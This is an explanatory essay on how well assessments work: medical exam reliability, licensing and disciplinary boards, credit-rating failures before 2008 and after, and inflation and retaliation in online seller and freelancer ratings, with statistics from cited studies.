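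As with other panels, adding judges makes the result more stable but doesn't remove errors the judges share, such as forgetting how hard the questions seemed when they were students.

### One patient is a poor test

Bedside examinations look more like real work than written ones, but they cover far fewer problems. Intensive-care doctors in Australia and New Zealand must examine two real patients, known as Hot Cases. They have ten minutes with each patient and ten more to answer questions from a pair of examiners. A mark of 5 out of 10 means an examiner would be comfortable leaving the candidate in charge of the unit with minimal supervision.

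*The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* (Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 592 Hot Cases. Scores from the two examiners who watched the same case correlated at 0.91, but a candidate's scores on two different cases correlated at only 0.30. If scores follow a bell curve, about 40% of candidates would pass one case and fail the other, compared with 50% if a coin toss decided each result.

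Differences between candidates explained 25% of the variation in scores. Another 63.4% came from the cases, because some patients were harder than others and because candidates did better on problems they happened to know. Examiners' harshness and other errors explained the remaining 11.7%. Averaging over two cases halves the variation from cases, and averaging over four examiners' scores divides the last part by four:

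reliability = 25 / (25 + 63.4/2 + 11.7/4) = 0.42

Even an unlimited number of examiners watching the same two cases would raise this only to 0.44. Sending the four examiners to four different cases would raise it to 0.57. To reach 0.8, the usual minimum for an important medical examination, the college would need 11 cases with two examiners each (22 examiner sessions) or 12 cases with one each (12 sessions).

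The examiners probably agreed less than the 0.91 suggests, since they discussed each candidate and could change their scores before recording them. That strengthens the case for having them work separately. The examination also includes a written paper and eight oral stations, so the final result should be more reliable than the 0.42 for the Hot Cases.

A candidate's result also depends on how harsh the examiner is. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* compared the harshness of 749 examiners in two periods of a British clinical examination and found a correlation of 0.46. Among the examiners who had seen the most candidates, the correlation was 0.60. An examining body can adjust scores for harshness this stable, but it can't tell from a candidate's work with two patients how they would have done with ten others.

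### Do better scores mean better doctors?

A board that licenses a doctor is predicting how that doctor will treat patients the board will never see. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (2007), tested this prediction on 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical examination between 1993 and 1996 and later practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, authorities in the two provinces had upheld 696 complaints against these doctors, about 3.1 a year per 100 doctors.

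Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 1.17 more upheld complaints a year per 100 doctors, an increase of 38% (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%). That is about 12 extra complaints per 100 doctors over ten years, so a low score is weak evidence about any one doctor. The true relationship is probably stronger, because the communication score came from only three or four cases and had a low reliability of 0.25 to 0.50. Wellbery notes in *Tips from Other Journals* that the relationship was strongest among the lowest scorers, whom a pass mark is meant to exclude.

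Complaints are an imperfect measure of care, since a skilled but rude doctor may attract more of them than a careless but charming one. Tamblyn and colleagues adjusted for the doctors' sex, specialty, province and country of training, but they calculated complaints per year of practice rather than per patient, so some doctors could have had more complaints just because they saw more patients.

Studies of patients' deaths avoid the first problem. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays by older Americans. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on ABIM's examination were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%).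 About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 stays. Patients of the top-quarter doctors were only 3.5% less likely to die within 30 days.

Confounding is a concern because high scorers may get jobs at better hospitals, where patients would do well under any doctor. Gray and colleagues therefore compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between their patients. High scorers could still have had patients who were easier to treat in ways the records don't show, but this is less likely because hospital patients seldom choose their doctor.

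Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of residency predicted none of the outcomes better than chance. Patients of highly rated doctors were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days than patients of low-rated doctors, but the confidence interval runs from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely, so the ratings could have some value that the study missed. Still, an examination seems to have detected something that supervisors did not notice in months of observation.

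A later ABIM study of more than 260,000 hospital stays found a similar 8% difference between high and low scorers on the quarterly questions. All of these stays came before the doctors' first year of answering the questions, so the scores reflect differences that already existed, and the study can't show that renewing certification makes anyone a better doctor. ABIM runs both tests and employs Gray, the second study's corresponding author.

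These studies do not show that the pass mark is in the right place, because they mostly compare doctors who passed with others who passed by more. While Canada was changing its rules, it licensed 52 doctors in Tamblyn's study who never passed the clinical examination. At the average rate, they would have had only about ten upheld complaints, too few to show whether failing mattered.

### Does requiring a licence raise quality?

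Even if examinations identify better doctors, requiring a licence could leave the public worse off. Licensing keeps some bad practitioners out, but it also raises prices, so some people may go without the service or find a worse substitute. Someone who can't afford an electrician may do their own wiring. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites several papers in which the economist Morris Kleiner and others found that people with licences earn more. Higher pay alone doesn't show whether licensing helps the public, because it could come from better work or from having fewer competitors.

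Anderson and colleagues studied whether licensing midwives affected health in the early twentieth century, when most American women gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began requiring midwives to be licensed. Some, such as California, demanded a diploma and an examination, while Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence. The researchers compared changes in deaths in states that passed these laws with changes elsewhere, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%. About 700 mothers died per 100,000 births at the time, so licensing prevented about 50 deaths per 100,000 births.

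The researchers found no link between the laws and deaths from tetanus or from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth. Those deaths should have fallen too if the states that passed the laws had been improving hygiene anyway.

The effect is surprisingly large, however, given that midwives attended only about half of births in 1900 and 11–13% by 1935. If they attended a third of births and the same share of deaths, deaths among their patients would have had to fall by more than a fifth to account for the whole reduction. A fall that large is possible if licensed midwives washed their hands and called a doctor sooner. Doctors had campaigned for tighter control of midwives, although studies at the time found more deaths among mothers attended by doctors than by trained midwives.

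The modern evidence on home improvement is less favourable to licensing. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied an online platform where customers hire tradespeople, and found that customers responded more to reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence. Stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or more customers returning to the platform.

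These results are compatible. The midwifery laws introduced licensing where there had been none, while Farronato and colleagues compared stricter rules with looser ones. The outcomes also differ in how easily customers can judge them, since a customer can tell whether an electrician was punctual but can't see a loose connection behind the wall.

### Rare disasters

Defenders of licensing can therefore reply that average satisfaction is the wrong measure, because licences are meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose that one in 10,000 jobs by unlicensed electricians causes a serious fire, and that licensing halves the risk. In a study with 100,000 jobs of each kind, we would expect ten fires from the unlicensed jobs and five from the licensed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each fire costs $1 million, licensing still saves an average of $50 per job, so it would be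 worth having if it raised the price of a job by less than that.

This is a good objection to relying on reviews, but it doesn't show that licensing prevents disasters. To find out whether it does, researchers have to count the disasters, as Anderson and colleagues did with deaths in childbirth.

In medicine, a few doctors account for much of the harm. In Illinois, the 2.37% of doctors with two or more paid malpractice claims accounted for 53% of all the money paid out (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2025, *Doctors Playing Lawyers*). Part of this is luck, because in any period some competent doctors will have two claims and many bad ones will have none. An entrance examination can't screen out a doctor who knows the rules and later decides to sell prescriptions, so a board can stop that doctor only by acting on what happens after it grants the licence.

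### Colleagues as judges

Medical professionals are a majority on every US state medical board except Rhode Island's. Governors usually choose the members, often after consulting the state's professional association. Members receive little or no pay and take a few days off work each quarter to serve.

When a licensing board receives a credible complaint, a consultant from the profession decides whether it describes improper practice. If it does, investigators collect records and interview witnesses, and members of the profession then decide whether the case should continue. The board's lawyer may send a private warning or bring formal charges. Most charges end in a negotiated settlement. Otherwise the board, or a panel of its members, holds a hearing much like a trial.

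Only about 2% of complaints against doctors lead to public discipline. Many complaints are mistaken or trivial, so this figure alone doesn't prove that boards are lenient. But boards also issue about eight private warnings for every public action, which is more worrying because it suggests that they find many of the complaints credible. A 2007 analysis found that even doctors with ten malpractice payouts had only a 33% chance of facing discipline.

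Allensworth, in *The Licensing Racket* (2025), argues that boards protect people already in the profession from competition and from the consequences of misconduct. Allensworth and Gallagher describe a Tennessee doctor who sold prescriptions for cash while on probation after an earlier drug case. He pleaded guilty to two federal felonies and came before a panel of three board members in 2019. The member who led the discussion was on his second day and had received two hours of training but no copy of the rules. "I saw someone who has a good heart," he said, and the board gave the doctor his licence back.

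Allensworth and Gallagher blame both sympathy for a colleague and a lack of legal training. A jury receives instructions on the law, but these board members had to rely largely on instinct.

Defenders of the boards answer that judging professional work takes professional knowledge, and that this need outweighs the risk of bias. Their argument is most convincing when the dispute is about a difficult diagnosis. But most disciplinary cases involve misconduct that a lay person can understand, such as fraud, selling drugs or sex with patients, and a panel can call expert witnesses for the rest. Board members also say that any public sanction can ruin a career, because insurers and employers may refuse to deal with the doctor. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Fallen Professional*, an extract from Allensworth's book, accepts that this concern has some merit.

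### Tennessee and the United Kingdom

Britain used to have a similar system, but changed it after Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered hundreds of patients. An independent tribunal now hears serious cases. Its panels combine doctors with lawyers and other lay people, and they must follow published guidance on penalties. Allensworth and Gallagher compared 264 Tennessee cases from 2016–2020 with 218 British ones from 2019–2020. They counted a penalty as severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, even temporarily.

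| | Tennessee | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary cases that ended in a severe penalty | 56% | 88% |
| Complaints, 2018 | 1 for every 7 doctors | 1 for every 30 doctors |
| Doctors who received a severe penalty, 2018 | 1 in 535 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe penalties as a share of complaints, 2018 | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Tennessee looks lenient in the first row because its figures include reprimands for lesser offences, while the British tribunal sees only cases that examiners have already judged serious. Tennessee gave severe penalties to a larger share of its doctors. Allensworth and Gallagher think this is because Tennessee has more misconduct, since American doctors can profit from selling prescriptions or performing unnecessary surgery. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true rate of misconduct in either place. Without it, we can't tell how many dangerous doctors each system misses.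 Harsher penalties could also mean that more doctors lose their careers unfairly.

Evidence on repeat offences has a similar gap. In a national study they cite, doctors who returned to practice after a moderate or severe penalty were more than 20 times as likely to be disciplined as doctors with a clean record. If 0.2% of doctors with a clean record were disciplined over some period, a rate 20 times as high would be 4%, so 96% of the returning doctors would not be disciplined again in that period. Some of that 96% may have reoffended without being detected.

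Both systems rely mainly on complaints, so they miss misconduct that patients don't notice or don't mind. Someone who buys an illegal prescription has no reason to report the seller. Allensworth and Gallagher suggest that boards look for suspicious patterns in prescribing records, malpractice suits and hospital discipline instead of waiting for a complaint. Such checks cost money, and licence fees fund most US boards, whose members have an interest in keeping those fees low.

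## Credit-rating agencies and the mortgage securities of 2008

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and sell, by how likely the borrower is to repay. Unlike medical boards, which rarely learn how a doctor's patients fared, the agencies eventually learn whether the borrower repaid. But they learn this years later, and the outcome of one bond is very weak evidence of whether its rating was right.

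### What a rating claims

S&P's scale runs from AAA (triple-A) through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to CCC and below. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into smaller steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB- or above are *investment grade*, and lower ones are "junk". Many pension funds and insurers can hold only small amounts of junk.

The borrower, or *issuer*, usually hires and pays the agency. A lead analyst studies the issuer's accounts, questions its managers and proposes a rating to a committee of analysts, which discusses it and votes. The issuer hears the result before publication and can appeal if it has new information. The agency then monitors the bond and may raise or lower the rating.

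*The transformation of the life insurance industry*, a 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that ratings rank borrowers without giving a precise probability of default. Researchers can still test the ranking by counting defaults in each grade. *Market Knows Best*, a 2026 working paper by Drexler and Polacek from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites S&P figures in which 0.51% of BBB bonds and 1.17% of BBB- bonds defaulted within three years. Among 200 bonds of each grade, we would expect about one default at BBB and two at BBB-, and chance could easily reverse the order. Among 5,000 of each, we would expect about 26 and 59, so the difference would be clear.

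Even that assumes bonds default independently. In a recession many companies fail together, so ten years of data may contain only one or two real tests.

Agencies have rated company bonds through many recessions, and bonds with lower grades have generally defaulted more often. They still do. Among publicly rated bonds that US life insurers bought between 2020 and 2024, Drexler and Polacek found a default rate of 0.09% a year for investment-grade bonds and 0.87% for the rest.

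### How risky mortgages became triple-A bonds

To make a *mortgage-backed security*, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. It divides the security into slices, or *tranches*. The top slice has first claim on the payments, so it loses nothing until the slices below it have lost everything.

Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a loan that defaults pays nothing. The bottom slice absorbs the first 15 defaults, the middle slice absorbs the next five, and the top slice absorbs the rest. If the loans default independently, the probability of more than 20 defaults is only 0.08%.

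Now suppose there is a 5% chance that house prices fall across the country. If they do, each loan has a 40% chance of default, and otherwise it has an 8.4% chance. The average loan is as risky as before:

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 8.4% = 10%

But a national fall in prices would almost certainly cause more than 20 defaults, so the top slice's chance of losing money is now 5%, about 60 times as high as before. An analyst who examined the loans one at a time would see no difference. Records from years of rising prices would show 8.4% of loans defaulting and no sign of the danger.

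Middle slices were harder to sell than top ones. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, bankers created a buyer for them, the *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO). This was a new security that pooled low-rated slices from many mortgage securities and was itself divided into slices. The agencies rated most of the new slices triple-A.

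Suppose a CDO holds the middle slices of 100 pools like the one above, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 of those middle slices do. If house prices fall nationwide, a typical pool has 40 defaults, enough to make its middle slice worthless. This happens to nearly all 100 pools at once, so the whole CDO becomes worthless too.

| | Chance of a loss if loans are independent | Chance of a loss if prices may fall nationally | Typical loss after a national fall |
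|---|---|---|---|
| Top slice of the mortgage security | 0.08% | 5% | 25% |
| Top slice of the CDO | Almost zero | 5% | 100% |

### From triple-A to junk

According to a statement at a June 2010 hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, Moody's gave triple-A ratings to 42,625 mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007. It gave 9,029 of those ratings in 2006 alone, more than 30 every working day. By comparison, only four American corporations had a triple-A rating by 2010. The mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were worth $869 billion, and 83% of them were later downgraded.

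The New York Times (2008) followed one of these securities, which Goldman Sachs assembled from $338 million of second mortgages to borrowers with poor credit. In a forced sale, the second mortgage lender gets money only after the first lender has been repaid in full, so it can end up with nothing if the borrower defaults. In August 2006, both Moody's and S&P rated the safest slice, worth $165 million, triple-A. Moody's cut it to the bottom of investment grade a year later and to junk in December 2007.

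Some downgraded slices kept paying in full, so the 83% downgrade figure overstates how many of these securities lost their investors money. But a triple-A rating is supposed to mean that a bond is safe even in a severe recession, and Moody's had withdrawn it from most of the securities it rated triple-A in a single year. If the errors in the original ratings had been random, many slices would have turned out safer than their ratings implied. Instead, the errors overwhelmingly made the slices look safer than they were.

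The downgrades themselves also did damage. A Senate panel found that the agencies kept giving top ratings for months after the housing market began to collapse, then downgraded securities en masse in July 2007 (Insurance Journal, 2011). The panel called these downgrades the crisis's "immediate trigger". Banks and investors had relied on the ratings instead of examining the loans. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that even a multibillion-dollar holding of highly rated mortgage securities would not have attracted attention from top management. CDOs built from other securities eventually accounted for 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide.

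### The issuer pays and can shop around

Many critics blame the agencies' fees. According to a 2010 statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities.

That shows a motive, but companies also pay for ratings of their own bonds, and those ratings held up much better. One likely reason is that most companies issue bonds only occasionally, so an agency loses little if one of them leaves. A few large investment banks arranged many of the mortgage deals, and each could take many future deals to another agency. The banks could also redesign a security until it just passed an agency's test, whereas a car manufacturer can't easily redesign its factories to get a better rating.

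*Ratings shopping* means asking several agencies for an opinion and publishing only the most favourable. It can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies are right on average, but their opinions of a security scatter around the correct rating with a standard deviation of one notch. An issuer that always publishes the highest of the three gets ratings that average 0.85 notches too high. If the securities are harder to judge and the standard deviation is two notches, the average excess is 1.7 notches.

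Ratings shopping therefore turns noise into bias, and the bias is largest for the most complex securities. It also grows with the number of agencies. If an issuer can choose among ten agencies whose ratings have a standard deviation of one notch, the published rating will be 1.5 notches too high on average. Averaging the ten ratings would have left no bias and much less noise. Investors who know that issuers shop can discount the published rating, but a regulation that refers to "AAA" treats every AAA rating the same.

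*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that triple-A slices of pre-crisis CDOs defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had. If issuers had been hiding unfavorable ratings, the slices with one rating should have done worse. However, the agencies raised their ratings beyond what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. The threat of losing an issuer may be enough to make an agency relax its standards, even if the issuer never leaves.

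Downgrades give simple ratings shopping slightly more support. Slices that only S&P had rated were more likely than others to be downgraded later. But more than 80% of slices had ratings from two or three agencies, so hidden opinions can't explain most of the failure.

### Did competition lower standards?

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest that investors demanded, and worse at predicting default. Legislators and regulators had hoped for decades that more competition would improve ratings.

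Fitch didn't win its customers at random, so it may have grown fastest where ratings were changing for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, a 2015 re-examination, sets out the opposing view that agencies won't inflate ratings because their reputations are too valuable to risk. That view is more convincing for ordinary company bonds, where mistakes come to light one by one. With mortgage securities, an agency could collect fees for years before a national fall in house prices exposed its mistakes all at once.

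Too little competition can also do harm. In theory, a monopoly agency gives the same grade to borrowers of differing quality, according to *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (2012). Frank Raiter, a former S&P manager, told Senate investigators that S&P wouldn't pay to improve its mortgage model because it already rated most of the market, often 92% or more, and a better model would bring in no extra revenue.

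Both problems arise because the paying customers don't choose agencies for their accuracy. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Issuers want high ratings, and investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded.

### Adjustments beyond the model

Analysts could also depart from their models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made the triple-A slice larger than its main model allowed. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed the smallest triple-A slices, and the likely reasons for an adjustment explained little of this pattern.

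The CDOs with large adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades than the others. An experienced analyst may have good reason to depart from a model, because he or she may know something that it leaves out. But if the analysts had such knowledge, the CDOs with large adjustments should have done no worse than the rest.

The agency's staff who monitored CDOs after they were issued used different assumptions from the staff who first rated them. Under the monitoring staff's procedures, 19.7% of CDOs would have had at least one triple-A slice that failed the main criteria.

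These adjustments help explain why some CDOs fell further than others, but not why so many mortgage securities fell together, because the model's results were too optimistic even before they were adjusted. The commission made the opposite criticism, that financial institutions and rating agencies had too often let mathematical models replace judgment.

### No data from a national fall in house prices

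The agencies say in their defence that everyone else made the same mistake. Witt (2010), a former Moody's analyst, testified that almost every major participant in the markets had failed to grasp the size of the housing bubble before 2007. The models relied on data from recent decades, when American house prices had fallen in some regions but not in the whole country at once. Such data would give no information about the 40% default rate in the example above.

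A single crisis is also weak evidence against a rating, because an agency that gives an event a 1% chance may just have been unlucky if it happens. But the commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that there had been many warnings, including a rapid rise in risky lending and reports of predatory lenders. Before the national housing collapse, the agencies could have tested their ratings against a hypothetical one. They could also have bought data on the newer, riskier loans, which Raiter said S&P had been unwilling to do.

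Missing data and bad incentives can reinforce each other. If a model underestimates the risk of certain loans, bankers who understand the model will fill their pools with those loans. An honest mistake then affects far more securities than it would if the bankers ignored the model. An agency that profits from the extra business has little reason to look for the mistake.

### What changed after 2010

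The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to inspect the agencies every year. The Act also required the agencies to disclose more about their methods and past accuracy, and required federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. Partnoy (2017) criticises the reforms in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* Issuers still choose and pay most agencies. Congress considered having an independent board assign agencies to complex securities, which would have stopped issuers from shopping for a first rating, but the SEC never adopted the proposal.

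One possible solution is to have investors pay for ratings. Drexler and Polacek cite earlier studies in which agencies paid by investors gave more cautious ratings, but American life insurers have since shown how this arrangement can fail.

State regulators require an insurer to hold capital against possible losses on its bonds, and the amount depends on each bond's rating. Until 2021 the requirement was the same for every rating from AAA to A-. That year the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the states' rules, introduced 20 levels, so almost every notch affected how much capital an insurer needed. An insurer that pays for a rating now has a reason to want a high one.

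### The dispute over private ratings

Many insurers use *private letter ratings*, which the agency discloses only to whoever pays for them. Regulators treat these the same as public ratings. Drexler and Polacek report that life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold after the NAIC proposed the new rules in 2017, to $478 billion in 2025. S&P Global (2026) gives $408 billion for September 2025, or 11.6% of the insurers' bonds. Smaller agencies, such as Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, according to SEC figures in the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

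Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential. But the insurers whose capital requirements rose most under the new rules also increased their use of private ratings most, which suggests they wanted to hold less capital.

Drexler and Polacek found that privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable bonds with the same public rating. That is about the usual gap between A- and BBB-, or three notches. Part of it compensates investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, which a rating isn't meant to measure. Defaults are a more direct test:

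| | Private rating, defaults a year | Public rating, defaults a year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 0.43% | 0.09% |
| Below investment grade | 0.80% | 0.87% |

After adjusting for other differences between the bonds, the researchers estimate that private ratings were about one notch too high overall and three notches too high among investment-grade bonds. These estimates rest on only 64 defaults of privately rated bonds in five years. They may also understate the gap, because the researchers counted a bond as having defaulted when an insurer reported it in the lowest regulatory category. That category usually depends on the rating, so the count would miss some defaults if an agency was slow to downgrade.

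Among bonds paying the same interest, privately rated ones defaulted hardly more often than the others. Buyers had apparently priced the risk correctly, whatever the rating. Drexler and Polacek conclude that inflated ratings are mainly a problem for regulators. The insurer collects the extra interest, while its policyholders depend on a smaller reserve of capital.

In June 2026, researchers at Columbia Business School also concluded that private ratings understate risk, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). They found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to incur a credit loss as publicly rated ones of the same grade, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. Institutional Investor reports that they estimated insurers would need $4.5 billion more capital,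 about 1% of the $481 billion insurers held in privately rated assets.

KBRA, which sells private ratings, replied that the $4.5 billion was a model estimate, not an observed shortfall. According to Private Equity Wire, it also said that the strongest evidence came from junk bonds, a small part of the market. The Chicago Fed's paper, published three months later, instead found inflated ratings concentrated in investment-grade bonds. That weakens KBRA's second objection, but because the two studies disagree, it is still uncertain exactly where the inflation lies.

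The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* says that an earlier NAIC report found private ratings to be 2.74 notches higher on average than assessments by the NAIC's own analysts, and that the NAIC withdrew the report after the industry complained. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives the gap as 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. Fitch used these figures to argue that investors should prefer its own ratings, and KBRA objected that Fitch was relying on retracted data. Both agencies stood to gain business from the argument. The gap also doesn't show whether the private ratings or the NAIC's assessments were right. Default records avoid that problem, so the Chicago Fed's small sample is more useful than the NAIC's comparison.

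According to the BIS paper, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking private ratings and makes ratings shopping easier. In late 2024, 23% of investments at life insurers linked to private equity firms relied on private ratings, compared with 8% at other life insurers. In 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the agencies about ratings shopping (Alternative Credit Investor, *US Senator writes to ratings agencies*, 2025). In September 2026, the NAIC defended its supervision of private credit in a reply to Warren (Claims Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). It was also planning new checks on ratings and valuations that month (Rodriguez, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, 2026).

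Since January 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have been able to challenge a rating they consider unreasonable. Even before then, some insurers had begun to avoid debt rated by smaller agencies, according to *NAIC proposal sees insurers snub debt rated by smaller agencies*. In a challenge, officials may compare the rating with other agencies' ratings of similar bonds, with their own assessment, and with the interest the bond pays. Drexler and Polacek found that interest rates predicted defaults better than private ratings did, and officials can check interest rates without waiting years for defaults. But bonds that are hard to sell also pay more interest, so officials who relied on interest rates alone would overrule some correct ratings.

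## Online reviews and seller ratings

Online marketplaces rely on customers to judge products and sellers after the sale, whereas credit-rating agencies employ trained analysts. Each customer gives a rating, often from one to five stars, usually after buying the product or dealing with the seller only once. The site averages the ratings and shows the result to future buyers.

Nobody checks whether these reviewers are competent, so the system relies on averaging many reviews. If a single review had a reliability of only 0.1, the average of 100 independent reviews would have a reliability of 0.92, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Real reviews are less independent, because reviewers often share prejudices and read each other's reviews.

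### How ratings can keep a seller honest

On eBay, buyers pay before the seller ships the goods. If a camera arrives broken, the seller can say that it worked when it left, and nobody can prove otherwise. Many such complaints are much harder to explain away. Suppose honest sellers get complaints about 1% of their sales, because of careless couriers and dishonest buyers. The chance that such a seller gets ten complaints in 100 sales is less than one in a million.

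In a small community, a trader who cheats a customer loses that customer and the customer's friends. Online buyers may never deal with the same seller twice and rarely know each other. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) compare the two settings in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* Public ratings substitute for the missing word of mouth by showing buyers how a seller treated earlier customers, so cheating one buyer can drive away others.

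Suppose a seller can gain $50 by sending a broken camera, but the bad rating will lower the price of each later sale by 20 cents. A seller who expects 1,000 more sales would lose $200, while one who expects 100 would lose only $20, so only the second would profit from cheating. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) observed this effect in a 60-round laboratory market. The quality that sellers delivered fell sharply towards zero at the end, when they had no future sales to protect.

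A cheat could also abandon the account and open a new one. This costs the seller money only if buyers pay newcomers less. If an established seller earns $2 more per sale, and a newcomer needs 200 sales to earn the same trust, then giving up the old account costs up to $400. The account works like a deposit that the seller forfeits by cheating. It gives buyers less protection against a seller who is about to retire or who bought someone else's well-rated account.

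### Ratings rise as standards fall

On one large online labour market, employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry, then rate their work. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) found that the average rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in all four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data.

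The freelancers may have improved, so the researchers looked for other signs of how satisfied employers were. They trained a model to predict star ratings from early written comments, then applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose too, which suggests that employers did become somewhat happier, but over six years they rose less than half as much as the actual ratings. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If employers' comments also became kinder over time, the true inflation was even larger.

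The platform also privately asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Over the following months, private scores fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose.

Freelancers couldn't retaliate with a bad rating, because the platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, but they could still complain or refuse to cooperate. After ten months, the platform began to publish the private scores, but only as averages over several employers, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which score. The scores immediately began to rise, while the written comments hardly changed. Employers probably didn't want to hurt someone's chances of finding work. They had less reason to fear the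 freelancers, since they were still effectively anonymous.

This reluctance to give low ratings grows as average ratings rise. Four stars is a good rating when the average is 3.7, but at an average of 4.85, four stars can lose a freelancer work, so a fairly satisfied employer gives five and pushes the average higher still. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where ratings are less personal, as with products on Amazon. They also see a conflict between making ratings matter and keeping them honest.

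More specific wording may help. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) describes a randomised trial on a labour platform in which answers such as "the best I have ever hired" reduced inflation. An employer can't truthfully say that about everyone. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) found no visible inflation in the new ratings during the test. Clients who hired often became more lenient, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings, but new clients who had not yet become more lenient kept joining. The test was too short to show whether new clients' standards would also slip over several years.

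### Retaliation on eBay

Fear of retaliation distorted ratings on eBay. Until 2007, buyers and sellers rated each other positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels studied about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left bad ratings, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

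Such exchanges made up less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left ratings, but the threat could silence many other buyers. In one sample from eBay's American site, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn. An earlier study that Bolton and colleagues cite estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. That estimate depends on assumptions about why people don't leave ratings, but it is far higher than 1.4%.

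The researchers tested two remedies in their laboratory market. One hid the buyer's and seller's ratings of each other until both had rated or the deadline had passed. The other kept the old ratings but added one that only buyers could give. Under the old rules, a seller with ten more positive than negative ratings had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality. Under either remedy, the chance was about 80%. Both remedies also made the market more efficient, but only the 27% gain from the buyer-only rating was statistically significant.

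eBay adopted the buyers' rating in 2007. Buyers could score a seller from 1 to 5 on four points, such as the accuracy of the description, and the seller saw only the averages. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest detailed score still gave the seller a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 46.8% of those who combined the lowest score with a negative public rating. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers anything but positive ratings.

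eBay used to remove ratings if both sides agreed, so a seller could also retaliate against a negative rating with another and then offer to cancel both. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets*, Bolton, Breuer and colleagues found that this tactic became less attractive when people could withdraw a rating without the other side's agreement.

Preventing retaliation may reduce the number of ratings, because many people rate a partner in the hope of getting a good rating back. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rate, they rated about 41% of purchases, compared with about 70% on eBay. Preventing retaliation doesn't necessarily lower the scores people give. When RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, began hiding ratings until both sides had rated, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but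 the average rating didn't change significantly. Filippas and colleagues cite a similar change at Airbnb that reduced five-star ratings by only 1.2%.

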